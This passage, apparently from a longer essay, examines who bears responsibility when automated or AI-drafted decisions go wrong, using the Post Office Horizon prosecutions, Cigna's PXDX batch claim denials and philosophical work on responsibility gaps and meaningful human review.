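All these rules depend on a court being able to find out what happened. The British Post Office cases show what can go wrong when a court relies on one side's computer to establish the facts.

From 1999, Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When the system showed money missing, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, British authorities prosecuted more than 900 sub-postmasters on the basis of Horizon data, and the Post Office itself was the prosecutor in about 700 of those cases. Some went to prison, including Seema Misra, who was pregnant when a court jailed her for 15 months in 2010.

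English criminal law once required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999 on the recommendation of the Law Commission, which reviews English law. Courts then fell back on an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Defendants in the Post Office cases therefore had to raise doubts about the computer system, although the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the information about its faults.

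In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a civil case brought by more than 500 sub-postmasters, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and criticised the Post Office for withholding material about the system's reliability and for, in effect, making defendants prove that no money was missing.

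Shahid also had to overcome a presumption, but she could do so by showing that two supposedly published cases did not exist, which anyone with access to a law library could confirm. The sub-postmasters needed Fujitsu's records of errors and of its own access. A benefits officer who denies approving "six months" could be in the sub-postmasters' position if the only evidence is a database that her employer and its vendor control. An external anchor or her own note would give her other evidence.

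Parliament quashed most of the remaining Horizon convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by legislation in 2024, but it left the presumption in place. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change it. One difficulty is that requiring proof that every computer is reliable could delay routine prosecutions, which is partly why Parliament abandoned the earlier rule. In August 2025 the American federal courts published a narrower reform for comment. Under the proposed Rule 707, a party offering certain machine-generated evidence without an expert witness would have to show that the evidence meets the reliability standards for expert testimony.

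The ministry proposed to focus on evidence that software generates and exclude ordinary digital records such as text messages, which software only stores. An AI-drafted letter doesn't fit easily into either group, because software composed the words and a person then adopted them.

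## Is it fair to hold the approver responsible?

The law can make someone pay for a harm without deciding that they deserve blame, as the EU does with manufacturers of defective products. Moral blame is harder to establish, because philosophers usually require that the person had control over what happened and knew, or could reasonably have found out, what they were doing. A driver whose brakes failed without warning lacked control, and a nurse who injected the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle had no reasonable way to know.

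A benefits officer who has the whole file and twenty minutes per letter meets both conditions. If she meant six weeks and the letter says "six months", she could have read the sentence and corrected it. If the doctor's note never reached the file, she can't tell from reading the file that a note is missing. If she has only ten seconds per letter, she can still refuse to approve one, but she can't tell which ones to refuse.

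### 1.2 seconds per claim

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna spent even less time than that, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna had a list, called PXDX, of the tests and procedures it accepted for each illness. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and company doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. The system is more than a decade old and much simpler than a modern drafting tool, but the doctors had the same role as an approver.

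Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months. Spending five minutes on each of those claims would have taken about 10,000 hours, which is roughly thirty doctors working full time for two months.

One of the refused claims was for a $350 blood test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, is a physician, and the test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna called it "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX refusal.

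Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who had no part in developing PXDX, rejected the company's explanation because Cigna had been paying these claims before.

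Two members of Cigna's health plans sued the company in California in July 2023. One of them, Suzanne Kisting-Leung, needed an ultrasound because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer. According to The Hospitalist, they accused Cigna of breaking state rules that require a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. They also relied on a California law against unfair competition, according to Crooks and Liars (2023). Two organisations that accredit health insurers opened investigations, and a congressional committee asked Cigna for its legal analyses of the process.

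If the former employees are right, the doctors who signed could choose whether to approve and knew almost nothing about the patients, but they did know they hadn't opened the files.

### The responsibility gap

The operator of an ordinary machine is usually responsible for what it does, as long as it works as the manual describes. If it suddenly explodes, the operator can say that nobody could have controlled that. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn are different. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict how such a machine will behave, so neither can fairly be held responsible. He concluded that society must either stop using these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what they do.

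The argument is weaker for a drafting tool than for a machine that acts by itself. The officer can't predict what the tool will write, but she can read the letter before it goes out. A gap in responsibility appears only if she has no real chance to read it. In that case, somebody decided how much time she would get, and that person could easily have predicted the consequences of giving her ten seconds, even without knowing how the letter would be worded.

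*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. The second claim is harder to accept for decisions about benefits. A man who has wrongly lost his income needs someone to explain the decision and correct it, whether or not anyone deserves blame.

### Blaming the nearest person

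Matthias worried that nobody would be responsible, whereas Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worried that the wrong person would be held responsible. Elish compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator with little control takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

Her first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. The plant's managers had known about trouble with a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. A presidential commission described these wider problems but also wrote that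 the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", and newspapers blamed human error in their headlines.

The officer whose screen shows "six weeks" when the file has "six months" is in a similar position, because she acts sensibly on false information. Elish's second example is relevant to the officer's skills. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Airbus knew about the problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but not yet on this plane. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They responded wrongly to a stall they should have been able to correct, and all 228 people on board died. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. An officer who has approved drafts for several years may similarly be out of practice when a case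 arrives that the tool can't handle.

Elish complains that "human error" usually refers to the person at the controls and not to the people who designed the controls. She doesn't claim that operators are blameless, and the crew at Three Mile Island did make the accident worse.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display suggested that it had delivered no dose. The manufacturer was blamed. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, and partly because the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. Wrong benefit letters also tend to come to light slowly, which may make people less likely to blame the officer who approved them. But her name is on the letter, and she had at least some opportunity to read it.

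### What meaningful control would require

Campaigners and governments have demanded "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without agreeing on what it means. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out to define it in a way that also covers civilian systems. The paper argues that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may only press a button whenever a light comes on, without the information or the options to do anything else. Even someone who significantly affects the outcome may lack meaningful control if they can't understand what the system can do.

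They build on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, and arrive at two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing:** people can always trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation, who has a proper understanding of the system and of their own moral role.

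Suppose the drafting tool can't read scanned documents, and the doctor's note is a scan. The agency wants its decisions to take account of medical reasons for leaving a job, but the tool can't respond to this one, so it fails the tracking condition.

It may fail the tracing condition too. Perhaps the vendor's engineer knows that the tool skips scans but doesn't know that doctors' notes matter in benefits law. The agency's manager knows the notes matter but has never asked whether the tool reads scans. The officer also knows the law, but nobody has told her how the tool works. Her signature lets an investigator trace the letter to her, but not to anyone who understood what the tool was doing. The agency could fix this cheaply by making one named person responsible for finding out what the tool can't read and telling the officers.

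### Choosing to sign without reading

A natural reply is that an approver who signs without reading has chosen to do so. Peter LoDuca, who signed the court filing with ChatGPT's invented cases, could have looked them up. He didn't know they were fake because he didn't check, which is a poor excuse. People judge drunk drivers in the same way, blaming a driver who was too drunk to avoid a crash because he was sober when he decided to drive to the pub.

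Another part of the reply is that an officer who approves a letter after ten seconds doesn't know whether it is wrong, but she does know that she hasn't considered the case, and the letter implies that she has. She is to blame for that false assurance even if the letter turns out to be correct. The same would be true of a doctor who, without looking at the patient's records, signed a letter calling a test medically unnecessary.

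The reply is much less convincing when the approver can't realistically refuse to sign. Suppose the officer is on probation and has to approve 60 letters a day. If she reads every file properly, she will finish about 20, lose her job and leave the rest to a replacement who signs them unread. A bank clerk who opens the safe for an armed robber has a choice too, but nobody blames the clerk for the missing money. Losing a job is a less serious threat than being shot, so it reduces the officer's blame without removing it.

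Her remaining blame depends on what else she could have done. She might have asked her manager in writing for more time, read the refusals before the awards, or marked the letters she had only skimmed. If the agency forbade her to mark them, it is mainly responsible for the false assurance. Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared, but ProPublica doesn't report what happened to doctors who worked slowly. A senior physician also has more freedom to object than a clerk on probation.

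### When a promise of human review protects the tool

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that making people responsible for checking can itself do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents on how officials should use algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, others require that a person be able to overrule the machine, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" human involvement.

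Green first objects that most research shows people can't do what these policies expect of them. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule software that assesses the risk of releasing a defendant, but typically to detain people it recommended for release. Green also thinks the task is badly conceived, because agencies buy an algorithm that predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes.

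Green's second objection is that the promise of review makes a faulty tool look safe and moves the blame to junior staff. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. So did the police chief, who said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". Yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

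In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is only useful if it sometimes changes a sentence, and when it does, the judge's discretion doesn't show whether the score is good enough.

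Green's first objection is too sweeping when applied to drafting tools. The Houston voters who checked their ballots against a written list found almost every altered vote, and the fact-checkers who saw an AI's estimates were more accurate than those who didn't. Green himself mentions an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County overruled many of an algorithm's errors. Whether review works seems to depend on the task and how the agency organises the review.

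Green's proposed remedy survives this criticism because it requires agencies to show that human review works. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and give evidence that its form of review is effective. It could start only after the public had reviewed and approved the report. Green would also give algorithms a smaller role where a decision needs more discretion or the algorithm is less trustworthy. For example, a well-tested program could calculate the warehouse worker's appeal deadline on its own. But a person should decide whether he had good cause to leave, because that takes judgement, and the tool should take part only if rigorous research shows that it helps.

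Public approval would be slow, and an agency might need it again after every major update. But it would put the names of the people who chose the tool on a public document, just as the officer's name is on the letter.

### Why keep a named approver?

These arguments don't show that the agency should take the officer's name off the letter. Lijo's example, in which a mistake takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to undo later, suggests one reason to keep it. Suppose the officer counts only 60 of those 600 minutes, because appeals go to another department. Checking is then worth her time only if more than 10% of drafts are wrong, since 5 / (60 − 10) = 0.1. If the tool errs in exactly 10% of letters, she would check none, and every mistake would reach a claimant.

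If the approver expects to explain her mistakes to a tribunal, she may count all 600 minutes and give each letter the 12 minutes that keep errors below 1%. Green mentions that automation can weaken operators' sense of control and responsibility, and being answerable might also counteract that effect.

The model doesn't show how real officers would react, and it assumes that they control their own time. If the manager allows ten seconds per letter, the officer can't spend 12 minutes on one, even if she might face a tribunal. The threat of a tribunal might even make her decisions worse. She may find it safer to follow the tool, because wrongly approving its draft is easier to defend than wrongly overruling it. She may also hide errors she notices too late. The agency would learn more if it required her to explain her decisions but punished her only for mistakes she had a fair chance to catch.

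### Limiting drafts to what people can review

The agency can give officers that chance by limiting the number of letters. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes that an institution cap its reviewers' total working time, for example at 100 hours a week. An item counts as finished only when someone has reviewed it to the required depth, and anything unfinished waits until the next period. Managers would use their own records to set the cap below the workload at which errors begin to rise, and would plant known errors to check that reviewers still catch them.

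If a proper review takes 20 minutes, three officers can approve about 67 letters a day. When 200 claims arrive each day, the queue grows by about 133 a day, and after a month more than 2,600 people are waiting. Without the cap, all 200 letters would go out on time and the agency would appear to be coping. The cap makes the shortage of staff visible, but it also delays decisions for claimants who may have no other income. To prevent these delays, the agency would have to hire more officers or stop reviewing some decisions. It could, for example, let a well-tested program grant straightforward awards and keep the officers' time for refusals.

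Hiring more reviewers may not be enough if AI also increases the number or length of the documents people submit. The paper calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. It therefore also proposes limits on how much each person can submit and extra hurdles for unusually heavy submissions. One possible hurdle is an hours-long wait in an office, though the paper doesn't recommend this in its current form because it would burden disabled people and those who live far away. Limits like these would be hard to justify for benefit appeals, since claimants have a right to be heard.

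Nobody has tried the whole scheme. In simulations based on assumed values, it postponed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring alone, but under pessimistic assumptions it usually gained no time. The paper covers patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit, and excludes cases where an institution controls the caseload of a fixed staff. A benefits agency is between the two, because it can't control how many people lose their jobs but does control how many drafts each officer receives.

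### What employers and vendors answer for

A cap would have made it more expensive for Cigna to refuse claims. Former executives said that refusing a claim in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper to pay many small bills than to review them. PXDX made refusals almost free. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it went ahead after estimating that this would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals and save about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $135 per refusal. If a doctor had been required to read the file for every refusal, most of that saving would probably have disappeared.

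The people who made this calculation had more control over the refusals than the doctors who clicked, and they knew more about the likely effects. We can decide who answers for a wrong letter from the benefits office in the same way, by comparing how much control and knowledge each person had.

| What went wrong | Who had control and knowledge |
|---|---|
| The officer had the full file and 20 minutes, and missed "six months" | The officer |
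| She missed it because she had ten seconds | Mainly the managers who set the pace, though she knew she hadn't reviewed the case |
| The tool skipped the scanned doctor's note | The vendor if it concealed this limit, or the agency if it knew and didn't tell the officer |
| The vendor exaggerated the tool's accuracy, so she checked less | The vendor, and the agency if it never tested the claim |
| Her screen showed "six weeks" but the file said "six months" | Whoever altered the system or neglected its security |

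These shares of responsibility don't have to add up to 100%. If the vendor concealed a fault and the officer also ignored a plain mistake in the same letter, neither can use the other's failure as an excuse.

The vendor also affects how long a proper review takes, since it can link each finding to a page of the file and publish an error rate for each type of case. The agency decides how many officers to employ and how many letters to send, so it is responsible for how much time officers have to review each letter.
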